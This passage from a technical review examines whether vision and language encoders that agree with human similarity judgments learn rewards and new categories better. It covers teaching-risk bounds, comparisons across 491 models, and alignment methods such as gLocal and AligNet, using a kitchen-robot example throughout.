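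### Whether the teacher's representation suits the task

A student who quickly learns what a teacher thinks also learns the teacher's mistakes. Sucholutsky and Griffiths name protein folding, drug design and social network analysis as areas where human representations may be the wrong target.

*Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) reports a robotics experiment in which the teacher was another encoder, DINOv2. The researchers trained four robot policies to match its features. They also scored DINOv2 and each policy on behavioural structure, which is high when states that lie close together in the features tend to call for similar movements. The two policies that scored below DINOv2 succeeded more often after the training, and the two that scored above it succeeded less often. Four policies are a small sample, but we would expect this pattern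 if a student gains only from a teacher whose representation suits the task better than its own.

### From a new category to the intended reward

Once Bob has located the wine glass among the objects he knows, he can decide what to call it. A reward function must assign a number to that location, and the number has to come from the owner's feedback about other things.

Jamieson and Nowak's count applies directly to some preferences. If the owner prefers behaviours that are closer to an ideal she has in mind, then "A is better than B" is a triplet with her ideal as the anchor. Their model also includes rewards that are weighted sums of features. In either case, a few dozen well-chosen comparisons could rank a hundred behaviours by preference, as long as her preferences depend on only a few dimensions that the encoder shares with her.

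The reward must also vary smoothly over that space, so that nearby things have similar rewards. In the eight scenes with full and empty cups, people placed a full cup only 0.5 from an otherwise identical empty one, while a plate and a sponge were 3 apart. If a full cup earns 1 and an empty cup 0, the reward changes by its whole range over the shortest distance in the space. A student that locates a scene to within 0.5 can tell whether it contains a plate or a sponge but may be unable to predict its reward.

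*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) extends the theory from categories to scores. Its student uses Gaussian process regression, which has smoothness built in, meaning that it assumes similar actions get similar scores. It predicts a new action's score from the scores of known actions, weighted by similarity. Suppose the student knows the scores of two actions whose similarity to each other is 0.2, and a new action has a similarity of 0.6 to both. The predicted score is 0.6 × (the sum of the two known scores) / (1 + 0.2). If the owner gave the known actions 2 and 1, the prediction is 1.5. If the student uses 0.3 for the new action's similarity to both, it predicts 0.75. If it instead makes an equally large error about the known actions, using 0.5 for their similarity to each other, it predicts 1.2.

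For simplified cases like this one, Wynn and colleagues show that the error grows steadily as the student's similarities depart from the teacher's. Misjudging how similar the new action is to the old ones increases the error more than misjudging how similar the old ones are to each other. In the kitchen, the more serious mistake would be misjudging how similar a wine glass is to a mug. Their curve has no left-hand arm because a student with a reversed similarity of −0.6 predicts −1.5, and nothing in the method corrects the sign.

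In this theory, the error is the gap between the student's prediction and the prediction that the same method would make from the teacher's similarities. It doesn't depend on the score the person would actually give the new action, so if the teacher's similarities lead to a wrong prediction, a student that reproduces it exactly has zero error.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure the loss in true reward when a student learns from a teacher's demonstrations. The teacher's reward is a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector *w* of length 1, and the student sees only a linear transformation *A* of those features. Haug et al. define the teaching risk, ρ, as the length of the part of *w* that lies along directions *A* erases.

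If the features in the eight scenes are category, shape and fullness, an owner who cares only about fullness has w = (0, 0, 1). For this owner, the encoder that keeps only fullness has a teaching risk of 0, and the encoder that keeps category and shape has a risk of 1, the maximum. For an owner with a weight of 0.8 on category and 0.6 on fullness, the fullness encoder has a risk of 0.8 and the category and shape encoder has a risk of 0.6, so the second encoder is safer.

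Haug and colleagues prove that if the student copies the teacher's behaviour to within ε, as far as the student can see, the gap in true reward is less than

ε / σ(A) + ρ · D

Here D is the largest difference in accumulated features between any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which *A* scales any direction it keeps. More demonstrations can shrink ε but not ρ · D. The factor σ(A) matters for features the encoder represents only faintly. An encoder with the same proportions as people in the eight scenes erases nothing, so its teaching risk is 0. But it halves differences in fullness, so σ(A) is 0.5, and a copying error of 0.1 can lower the reward by up to 0.2.

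One of their examples has five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a student who can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The teacher does best by going to the right-hand end and staying near it. To the student, this looks the same as going to the left-hand end, so a perfect demonstration may produce the worst possible copy. A teacher who moves back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour earns less but limits how badly the student can do, because even the worst copy stays within one cell of the middle.

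The friend's kitchen must also lie within the space that Alice and Bob share. Sucholutsky and Griffiths define *e* for triplets drawn from a particular collection of inputs, so an encoder that flips 10% of triplets in a bright kitchen might flip 40% in a dim one, which would raise the multiplier from 1.9 to 34. Their preliminary theory of distribution shift doesn't cover this case, because they model a shift as a movement of category centres and prove their result assuming that the movement leaves the teacher's triplets unchanged.

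The friend's objects may also vary in a way that the owner's don't. If everything in the owner's kitchen is equally sturdy, the robot can learn that she cares about breakage only from comparisons involving something like a wine glass.

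## Do encoders that agree more with people learn better from few examples?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the theorem's U-shaped prediction on existing vision models. The models that agreed most with people learned best from few examples. Those that agreed least also beat those with average agreement, though it is doubtful that this confirms the theorem. Other researchers have compared agreement with classification accuracy, resistance to attack and the way people learn. Their findings range from a strong positive relationship to a negative one, largely because they asked people to judge different things and tested different sets of models.

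### A comparison of 491 vision models

All 491 models came from one public library and had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured agreement against more than 425,000 similarity judgments by about 1,200 people, covering six sets of photographs, and averaged each model's score over the six. They tested few-shot learning on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of thing. For each test, they trained a classifier, either a linear probe or a small neural network, on the frozen encoder's outputs for between 1 and 80 labelled examples of each kind, then tested it on the remaining photographs.

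For each measure of agreement, the five models that agreed most with people were compared with the five that agreed least and the five closest to the average. The top five were far more accurate at every number of examples, and the bottom five tended to be more accurate than the middle five. The order was the same on three collections of unusual pictures. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that fool most ImageNet classifiers, ImageNet-R contains pictures of paintings, toys and statues, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. The table gives the average percentage of pictures that each group classified correctly.

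| Pictures | Measure of agreement | Five most agreeing | Five nearest the average | Five least agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Pearson | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| ImageNet-A | triplets | 44.6 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet-R | Pearson | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet-R | triplets | 54.3 | 41.8 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Pearson | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | triplets | 40.3 | 29.9 | 37.0 |

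The gaps are large by Pearson correlation but smaller by triplet agreement, the measure the theorem uses. On ImageNet-R, the models with the highest triplet agreement beat those with the lowest by only four points. Each row is also based on only 15 of the 491 models, and the averages don't adjust for some models being better classifiers than others.

To use the whole sample, Sucholutsky and Griffiths scored each model by its squared distance from the average agreement, measured in standard deviations. If the average were 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.1, models at 0.6 and 0.2 would both score 4. A positive correlation with this score means that models far from the average in either direction tend to do better, not that more agreement is better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that when high agreement can't be achieved, it may be better to avoid agreement altogether.

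After a correction for ImageNet accuracy, the correlations between this score and accuracy on the three collections ranged from 0.11 to 0.24, so the score explains roughly 1% to 6% of the variance that ImageNet accuracy leaves unexplained. The result was stronger for few-shot learning. Agreement explained about 20% of the variance when the classifier saw one example of each class, which is a lot for a single number measured on other photographs. But ImageNet accuracy alone has a correlation of 0.68 with one-shot learning on CIFAR10, a sister collection with ten classes, and so explains 46% of the variance there. Its correlations with accuracy on the three unusual collections are between 0.81 and 0.86. ImageNet accuracy is therefore the more useful single number for choosing an encoder.

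However, ImageNet accuracy has almost no relation to one-shot learning on pictures that look nothing like ImageNet, such as small greyscale pictures of clothing (0.10) and handwritten digits (0.07). Agreement still has a statistically significant relation to learning on both, though a weaker one than on CIFAR100, so general quality is unlikely to explain the relation there. A robot's view of a cluttered counter differs from the single-object photographs that people usually judge, so an agreement score from those photographs would probably predict less in the kitchen than on CIFAR100.

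### Where the bottom of the U lies

Under the theorem, the U is lowest at 50% triplet agreement. Sucholutsky and Griffiths center their U on the average of the 491 models, which need not be the same point. Their scatter plots also show Pearson correlation, on which an encoder unrelated to human judgment scores 0 rather than 0.5.

The two scales can be converted, at least roughly. If similarities follow a bell curve, a correlation of *r* corresponds to a triplet agreement of

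1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Encoder A, from the example with four photographs, had a Spearman correlation of 0.54. The formula gives a triplet agreement of 68% for that correlation, and the encoder's actual agreement was 67%. A correlation of 0 corresponds to 50% agreement, 0.2 to 56%, and 0.5 to 67%.

In their supplement, Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention that some older, weaker models have agreement "near 0.5", without saying on which scale. If they mean triplet agreement, the theorem correctly predicts that these models learn worst. If they mean Pearson correlation, as in their plots, the weak models agree with people on about two-thirds of triplets, and the bottom of the observed U is not where the theorem predicts. The theorem would then predict that a model with a correlation of 0.2 needs about seven times as many answers as a model with 0.5. In the data, models with below-average agreement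 learned better than those with average agreement, so the left side of the U would be evidence against the theorem.

The second reading seems more likely, because a model on the theorem's left arm would have to disagree with people on most triplets. With results for each model, one could settle this by plotting few-shot accuracy against triplet agreement and checking whether accuracy is lowest at 50% agreement.

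Two other details suggest that the U has a more ordinary cause. First, the list of models includes four from the BEiT family, so up to four of the five least-agreeing models could be close relatives. The left side of the U might then largely reflect whatever makes BEiT learn well despite its low agreement. Second, the supplement also reports a weak U between agreement and ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The theorem doesn't explain that U, because it concerns learning from few examples and these models learned ImageNet from over a million labelled photographs. This suggests that the models near the average are simply weaker. The MobileNets, a family of small networks for phones, fit this pattern, since almost all have low-to-medium agreement and low few-shot accuracy.

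### Agreement about objects and agreement about image quality

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models' agreement with people's odd-one-out choices had a correlation of only 0.099 with ImageNet accuracy. Among models trained on images paired with text, the relationship was negative. The correlation rose only to 0.222 after they fitted a linear transformation to human choices. They also ran the odd-one-out task with answers taken from CIFAR100's own category groupings, and ImageNet accuracy predicted performance on this version very well. Good classifiers therefore group things by formal category, which isn't the same as grouping them as people do. Sucholutsky and Griffiths' few-shot test used CIFAR100 labels, so it probably favoured models that match those categories.

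Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared layers of the same network. In networks trained with the standard classification objective, the final layer, which outputs a score for each category, agreed better with people than the layer before it. But linear classifiers for new tasks did not perform better when trained on the final layer. Both layers came from the same network, so differences in data, size or training cannot explain this mismatch between agreement and performance.

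A single encoder's agreement with people also varies by subject. The models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested represented food and animals much as people do, but matched people poorly on sports equipment and royal objects. Models trained on images and text were among the best on animals and among the worst on vehicles. An encoder's average agreement over all subjects may therefore be a poor guide to its agreement on mugs and sponges.

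*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) tests whether encoders respond to image distortion as people do. It uses 25 photographs with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, which makes 3,000 pairs of an original and a distorted copy. People had rated how bad each copy looked. The researchers correlated these ratings with the distance between an encoder's features for the original and the copy. Larger models agreed less with people, as did models that had seen each training image more often and models trained with stronger data augmentation, which alters training images so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. All three changes usually improve classification, and the more accurate classifiers consistently agreed less with people.

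Kumar, Houlsby and Kalchbrenner (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, found the same inverse relationship across several families of modern networks. When they varied one network's depth, width or training time, accuracy and agreement rose together up to a point, beyond which improving one worsened the other. Some shallow networks, and some trained for fewer than five passes through ImageNet, agreed with people as well as the best networks trained directly on human judgments of image similarity.

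These results don't contradict Sucholutsky and Griffiths, because a model can ignore blur and still represent mugs as similar to glasses. Ignoring picture quality may even help in the friend's kitchen. If someone showed the owner pictures of the same counter in bright and dim light, she would probably say the dim one looks worse, but she wants the robot to treat the cups the same way in both. An encoder that agreed with her about picture quality would place the two pictures further apart, and a reward head might respond to the difference.

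The same change in training can affect agreement about objects and agreement about image quality differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that more varied training data improved agreement about objects and that model size made no difference. For image quality, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that going from 1.3 million to 13 million different images had little effect when the total number of images seen stayed the same, while increasing model size reduced agreement.

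Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to say where in an image an encoder's features would respond and to describe what the features represent. People understood the features better when the encoder agreed with them about broad similarities between categories, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for the first task. Agreement about fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, showed no clear relation to performance on either task. With only six encoders compared, these correlations are very uncertain. They also concern how well people can understand an encoder. That could help an owner find out why her robot misbehaves, but it doesn't make the robot learn faster.

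### Agreement and resistance to attack

The models that agree most with people are accurate on ImageNet-A, but its photographs are unaltered, so this doesn't show whether the models also resist adversarial attacks. These attacks search for tiny changes to the pixels, often invisible to people, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran a standard set of such attacks on 118 models at three strengths and compared the results with the models' scores on 106 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a model's features with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, and others compare its responses with people's behaviour. A third group, which the researchers call engineering benchmarks, measures accuracy under conditions such as low contrast.

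Average benchmark scores only weakly predicted accuracy under attack. The neural benchmarks explained at most 13% of the variance. The behavioural benchmarks explained 7.1%, and only for the weakest attack. The engineering benchmarks reached 27%, but they measure accuracy on difficult pictures, not agreement with people. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with accuracy under the stronger attacks.

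A few individual benchmarks, especially those concerned with texture and shape, correlated with robustness much more strongly than the averages did. In their conclusion, Hoak and colleagues say these benchmarks measure a preference for texture over shape, but they elsewhere describe several of them as giving higher scores to models that identify objects by shape. If so, the models that resist attack resemble people in relying on shape. The finding needs confirming on new models, because 106 benchmarks and three strengths of attack give 318 correlations, and about 16 of these would pass the usual test of significance even if no benchmark were related to robustness.

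*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) started instead with four models already trained to resist attack. The researchers generated 1,008 images, each designed so that two of the models confidently disagreed about its category. One model might classify an image as a golden retriever and another as a lion. Sixty people then chose between the two categories. Each model matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images generated to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

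The comparison is less damning than it looks. The two models give opposite answers on every image, and a person has to side with one of them, so the average over the four models must be about 50%. As the researchers point out, one model could still have matched people closely while the others did badly, so it is informative that none did.

A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in generating the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A model's agreement with people was not significantly correlated with its size, ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). With only 17 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so a moderate relationship may still exist. All 17 were also among the most robust models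 available, so the test may have missed a relationship that would appear if weaker models were included.

### Learning the same rule as people

In the study closest to the kitchen owner's case, people learned a reward from feedback. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) showed 82 people two photographs at a time for 60 rounds. The participants picked the one they thought would pay more and then saw what each was worth. The reward followed a hidden rule based on a property such as how metallic the object was. In a second task, 91 people learned to sort photographs into two categories by a similar rule. No photograph appeared twice, so participants had to generalize from the start, and they learned the rules within a few rounds.

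The researchers then gave the same feedback to linear models built on the features of 86 pretrained networks. They scored each network by how well its linear model predicted people's choices, including their mistakes. CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, predicted best. Networks also tended to score higher when their features were more similar to a description of the photographs based on 49 properties, which other researchers had derived from human odd-one-out judgments (rank correlation 0.67).

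But each hidden rule was one of those 49 properties. An encoder that resembles the description is therefore likely to have a direction in its features that corresponds to the rule, which a linear model only has to find. The owner's wish that cups move one at a time is not such a property, because nobody would mention it when comparing photographs of objects. The score also measures whether a network learns like people, which can differ from learning well. In the category task, 16 networks predicted people's choices better than the 49 properties did, although the properties contained the exact rule.

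Demircan and colleagues also compared networks trained on the same 15 million images. Some used CLIP, which learns to match images to captions, and others used SimCLR, which learns to give an image and an altered copy of it similar features. The SimCLR networks were closer to the 49 properties and separated the kinds of object better, both of which had correlated with success across the 86 networks. Yet they did worse than the CLIP networks, both at the tasks and at predicting people's choices. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because captions may carry more information than altered copies. But it shows that a correlation across a mixed collection of networks can mislead an engineer choosing between two particular networks.

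### Families of models

Such a reversal can easily occur when models come in families. Suppose three small models agree with people at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and have few-shot accuracies of 30%, 28% and 26%. Three large models agree at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and have accuracies of 50%, 48% and 46%. Across all six, the correlation between agreement and accuracy is 0.79. Within each family it is −1, because accuracy falls by 2 points each time agreement rises by 0.1. The positive correlation comes entirely from the difference between the families, which might be due to training data or anything else that the large models share.

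Many of the 491 models in Sucholutsky and Griffiths are closely related. Twenty-four are versions of EfficientNet, in eight sizes and three training recipes. The significance tests treat each model as independent evidence, so they make the results look more certain than they are.

Comparisons within families avoid much of this problem, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths report mixed results from them. Deeper versions of ResNet agreed more with people but learned no better from few examples, while deeper versions of a later variant, ResNet-RS, learned better without agreeing more. Adding batch normalization, a technique that stabilizes training, to an older network called VGG lowered its agreement and slightly improved its few-shot learning. Agreement and learning rose together in larger versions of the Swin Transformer, in models trained to copy a stronger network, and in models trained first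 on a larger version of ImageNet. Both kinds of training could improve agreement and learning without one causing the other.

The strongest correlations come from language models. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models about 35,000 triplets each, drawn from 128 everyday concepts such as "lion" and "banjo". They built a map of the concepts from each model's answers and measured how closely it matched a map built from human judgments. The closeness of the match correlated at 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and at 0.36 with MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Agreement with humans therefore accounts for 55% of the variance in BIG-Bench Hard scores and 13% in MuSR scores.

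These correlations may partly reflect how the researchers measured agreement. They put each question in words and told the model to answer with the name of one item, rather than comparing its internal features with human judgments. A model that follows instructions badly will answer erratically and so seem to disagree with people, whatever its internal features are like. Training models to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of agreement, and agreement had a correlation of 0.68 with a test of instruction-following. The models also ranged from 100 million to 42 billion parameters, and larger ones tended to agree more with people. Studdiford and colleagues controlled for model family when they looked for the causes of agreement, but their correlations with test scores are simple ones across all the models.

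The relationship weakens at the top of the range. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, yet open models with much lower scores agreed better with people. Agreement was also notably high for fastText, a far smaller and older system that assigns each word a fixed vector. An engineer choosing among the most capable models would therefore learn less from an agreement score than one would expect from the figure of 0.74.

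Agreement and few-shot learning could also be correlated because learning from few examples produces agreement. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, tested this with four frozen vision encoders. They trained a network to learn thousands of small tasks, each from a short series of images. In one task it might have to work out that the target images showed fabric items, and in another that they showed small animals. The researchers kept only the linear transformation the network had learned to apply to the encoder's features. They used no human similarity judgments in training, but for all four encoders the transformed features predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the original features did.

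Much of the gain seems to have come from practice at learning quickly. A second network saw the same concepts but never had to learn a new one from a few images, and its features matched people less well in most comparisons. Training on textures and parts of objects also helped less than training on whole categories. Human ideas entered indirectly, because the researchers extracted the concepts automatically from CLIP, which had learned from captions that people wrote.

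The transformed features also better predicted how people learn new categories. On the reward task with hidden rules, they improved these predictions for two encoders but made no clear difference for the other two, one of which was CLIP. If encoders usually come to agree with people because they are good at learning new concepts, raising an encoder's agreement directly may not make it learn faster.

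## Does training an encoder to agree with people improve it?

Training one encoder to agree better with people, and measuring its performance before and after, is a more direct test than comparing existing networks. Encoders changed in this way usually learn somewhat better from few examples, if the change preserves their fine detail. It is less clear that the human judgments cause the improvement. In the study with the most informative control, encoders that copied a stronger network, without using human judgments, gained most of the same benefit. These studies measured recognition, counting and similar tasks rather than learned rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about the kitchen robot.

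### Stretching features to fit odd-one-out choices

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation to people's odd-one-out choices. It improved agreement with people, but they left open whether it made an encoder more useful. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four CLIP encoders and four older networks trained on ImageNet.

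The transformation replaces an encoder's feature vector x with Wx + b, where W is a square matrix and b is a vector. The similarity S of two pictures is the dot product of their transformed vectors. The model of a person's choice among pictures i, j and k is

P(k is the odd one out) = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

If S is 2 for a mug and a glass, 1 for the mug and a plate, and 0 for the glass and the plate, the model gives the plate a 67% chance of being the odd one out. Training adjusts W and b to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The simplest version, which the researchers call naive, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of W's squared entries to prevent overfitting.

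The naive version damages the encoder because THINGS supplied only one photograph for each kind of object, so nobody compared two mugs. Features that distinguish one mug from another do little to predict people's choices, and keeping them increases the penalty, so training shrinks them. In one CLIP encoder, only 12% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbour after the naive transformation. The transformed encoder also seemed insensitive to pose, colour and the number of objects in a picture. The kitchen owner's rule concerns how many cups move at once, so this encoder would be a poor basis for her reward.

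To limit the damage, the researchers replaced the penalty with one on the difference between W and a multiple of the identity matrix. Such a multiple keeps every feature in its original proportion, so features that the choices give no information about stay roughly as they were. With this penalty alone, 74% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour. The researchers then added a term to protect local structure. It converts each ImageNet photograph's similarities to the others into probabilities that favour close neighbours, and penalises changes that the transformation makes to those probabilities. The full version, called gLocal for "global-local", kept the nearest neighbour for 76%.

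The table gives results for three of the CLIP encoders. Agreement is odd-one-out accuracy on objects not used in the fitting. Five-shot accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier trained on five labelled pictures per class, averaged over six datasets. In anomaly detection, the method has seen only normal pictures of one class and must spot pictures that don't belong. The score is the percentage chance that it rates a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal picture.

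| CLIP encoder | Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, OpenAI's data | agreement | 52.8 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| | five-shot accuracy | 53.1 | 41.2 | 55.0 |
| | anomaly detection | 89.7 | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| ViT-L, OpenAI's data | agreement | 46.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| | five-shot accuracy | 67.7 | 47.6 | 69.9 |
| | anomaly detection | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |
| ViT-L, LAION-2B data | agreement | 47.5 | 60.5 | 60.4 |
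| | five-shot accuracy | 71.1 | 50.7 | 72.3 |
| | anomaly detection | 94.8 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

The naive and gLocal versions agree with people almost equally well, but their five-shot accuracies differ by 14 to 22 points. Before rounding, the naive version's agreement is slightly higher for all three encoders, so an engineer who chose by agreement alone would pick the less accurate version each time.

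The gain over the original encoder is much smaller, at one to two points of five-shot accuracy, but it is larger on tasks that depend on broad categories. Entity-13, from the BREEDS collection, has 13 broad classes, and its test pictures show subclasses missing from the training examples. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognize poodles. There, gLocal raised the ViT-L encoder trained on OpenAI's data from 65.3% to 71.9%. In a similar anomaly-detection test with unfamiliar subclasses, it raised the same encoder's score from 73.7 to 87.1. On the most detailed tasks, naming textures and telling apart the 100 classes of CIFAR100, the two encoders trained on LAION data got slightly worse.

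Changes in individual distances show why broad categories benefit. In the original ViT-L encoder, curry was slightly farther from scrambled egg (cosine distance 0.30) than grass was from a wallet (0.28). After gLocal, the distance between the two foods was 0.40, and the distance between grass and the wallet was 1.06.

The method failed on the ImageNet networks. All four lost five-shot accuracy on each of the four datasets that don't come from ImageNet, and AlexNet's accuracy at recognizing scenes fell from 26.4% to 19.1%. Anomaly detection mostly got worse too. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks lack the concepts people use to organize objects. A linear transformation can't add missing concepts because it only rescales and recombines the features an encoder already has.

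### Retraining the whole encoder with a teacher

Adding new features means changing the encoder's internal weights, which takes far more varied judgments than people have supplied. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) retrained encoders directly on the THINGS choices. In almost all settings, the retrained encoders had lower one-shot accuracy on ImageNet than the originals, and their agreement with people rose less than with the paper's own method, AligNet.

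AligNet uses a second network, the teacher, as a stand-in for people. The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that also learned from images and captions. The researchers fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS choices, much as in the earlier work, but trained it to match both the choices and estimates of how divided people would be on each triplet. This raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%, out of a maximum of about 67%.

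The teacher then grouped ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs into broad clusters. The researchers drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher gave each possible choice. They trained a range of student encoders to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The students ended up agreeing with people about equally well, whatever their starting point. DINOv2 went from 51.2% to 62.1% on THINGS, and a vision transformer trained only to classify ImageNet went from 34.9%, barely above guessing, to 60.5%. The researchers also collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. On triplets of quite different things, the students matched the majority choice 66% to 69% of the time, whereas an individual person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time.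 The gains were smaller on triplets from within one category. On older ratings of similarity within single categories, agreement improved for animals and cars but not noticeably for fruit, vegetables or furniture. The researchers think animals and cars did better because THINGS contains more of them. An owner who wants the robot to treat her kinds of fruit differently might therefore see little benefit.

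The researchers tested four encoders on one-shot learning with ten datasets, before and after the training, and accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases. The largest gain was on a set of pet photographs, where DINOv2's accuracy rose 2.7-fold. Every encoder improved on all four BREEDS datasets. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that fool most classifiers, the average gain was 5.6 percentage points and the largest in the main comparison was 9.5.

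Gains on other kinds of unusual picture were smaller, averaging 1.8 points of accuracy on blurred or noisy photographs and 1.4 points on paintings, sculptures and similar images. The SigLIP students got slightly worse on both. A newer encoder, SigLIP 2, gained little or lost accuracy on the unusual versions of ImageNet, but still improved in most of the few-shot and BREEDS tests. Weaker encoders usually improved most, so a team that already uses a strong encoder will probably gain less than the headline figures.

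The BREEDS results also need a caveat, because the AligNet triplets came from the whole ImageNet training set and BREEDS is built from ImageNet's classes. A student that had to extend "dog" from Dalmatians to poodles had already been trained on the teacher's judgments about poodles. On two of the four BREEDS datasets, an encoder trained on AligNet from random weights did nearly as well as encoders with ordinary pretraining, which suggests that the test closely resembles the training. On one-shot ImageNet, where general visual knowledge matters more, the same encoder reached about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP student of the same size. The robot would have no such training for an unfamiliar kind of glass.

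### Judgments about pose and layout

People's choices in THINGS mostly reflect what kind of thing an object is. The NIGHTS dataset records a different sort of similarity. It has about 20,000 triplets of synthetic images, each made up of a reference and two variations with roughly the same content that differ in features such as pose, layout, shape and colour. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference. Fine-tuning vision models on such judgments produced the DreamSim metric.

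Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, start by observing that existing vision models give the wrong weight to attributes such as scene layout, the subject's location and camera pose. Their training loss compares the encoder's distances from the reference to the two variations. The loss is zero if the variation people chose is closer by at least 0.05, and otherwise equals the shortfall from that margin. For example, if the encoder puts the chosen variation at a distance of 0.30 and the other at 0.28, the loss is 0.07.

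According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), encoders aligned in this way did better than the originals at counting objects, finding the same object in other pictures, and segmentation (marking out the regions of an image). On other tasks, including medical images and frames from 3D environments, Sundaram and colleagues report only that performance was "widely preserved". The 3D frames are probably closer to what a moving robot sees than most photographs are. The gain in counting is more encouraging for the owner, whose rule depends on the number of cups.

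Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beginning with You*, used the NIGHTS judgments at the start of training instead of the end. They trained a new vision encoder on the triplets with the same kind of loss, then trained it together with a text encoder on 15 million captioned images. The first stage took about three GPU-hours and the second about 3,800. The comparison model started from random weights and went through only the second stage.

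The researchers tested both models zero-shot on 29 datasets, matching each picture to a category name without labelled examples. The model that began with human judgments was more accurate on 23 datasets, worse on five and tied on one. On ImageNet it scored 18.9% and the comparison model 15.1%. Both figures are low because 15 million images is a small training set for this type of model, so the result may not carry over to larger models. On a counting task with eight possible answers, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 16.1%, but guessing gives about 12.5%, so neither model could count reliably.

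The size of the ImageNet gain is also hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues report a gain of 3.8 points, but they also cite evidence that an unusually good or bad random starting point can change ImageNet accuracy by several points. The 23 improvements are not independent confirmations, because they all come from the same pair of trained models.

Some researchers use records of where people look instead of similarity judgments. Fel and colleagues trained networks to rely on the image regions that people find informative, without losing accuracy. Colin and colleagues compared six encoders and found that how well people could understand an encoder's features was significantly related to its agreement with people about broad similarities, but not to its overlap with the regions people attend to.

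### How much of the gain comes from people

An encoder trained to agree with people may improve because of the extra images, a strong teacher or the terms that protect its structure, rather than the human judgments. *Beginning with You* compares an encoder first trained on NIGHTS with one that starts from random weights, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the judgments from that of the 20,000 extra image triplets. Comparing a fine-tuned encoder with its original cannot isolate the effect of the judgments either.

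Muttenthaler and colleagues ran two checks on gLocal. In one, they removed the human choices and kept only the terms that preserve the original structure, and performance didn't improve. In the other, they replaced each human choice with a random pick from the two pictures the person had not chosen, and fitted the transformation as before. The resulting CLIP encoders did slightly worse than the originals on the few-shot and anomaly tasks and much worse than gLocal.

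The content of the judgments therefore matters, but beating reversed judgments is easy. When people pick the plate as the odd one out among a mug, a glass and a plate, the odd one out in the reversed data is the mug or the glass, so training on that data pushes the mug and the glass apart. Almost any sensible grouping of objects would do better, including one from a dictionary. Randomly shuffled judgments would be a more neutral comparison, and a good model's judgments would be a harder one.

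AligNet includes the harder comparison, repeating the whole procedure without fitting the teacher to human choices. The teacher still clustered the photographs and labelled the triplets, but it used its original features. The table gives the resulting odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS for six students, in per cent.

| Student | Original | Trained by the teacher without human judgments | Trained by the teacher with human judgments |
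|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, ImageNet classifier | 34.8 | 49.3 | 60.8 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet classifier | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| CapPa, image captioner | 40.6 | 47.0 | 62.1 |
| SigLIP | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |
| DINOv1 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 60.6 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |

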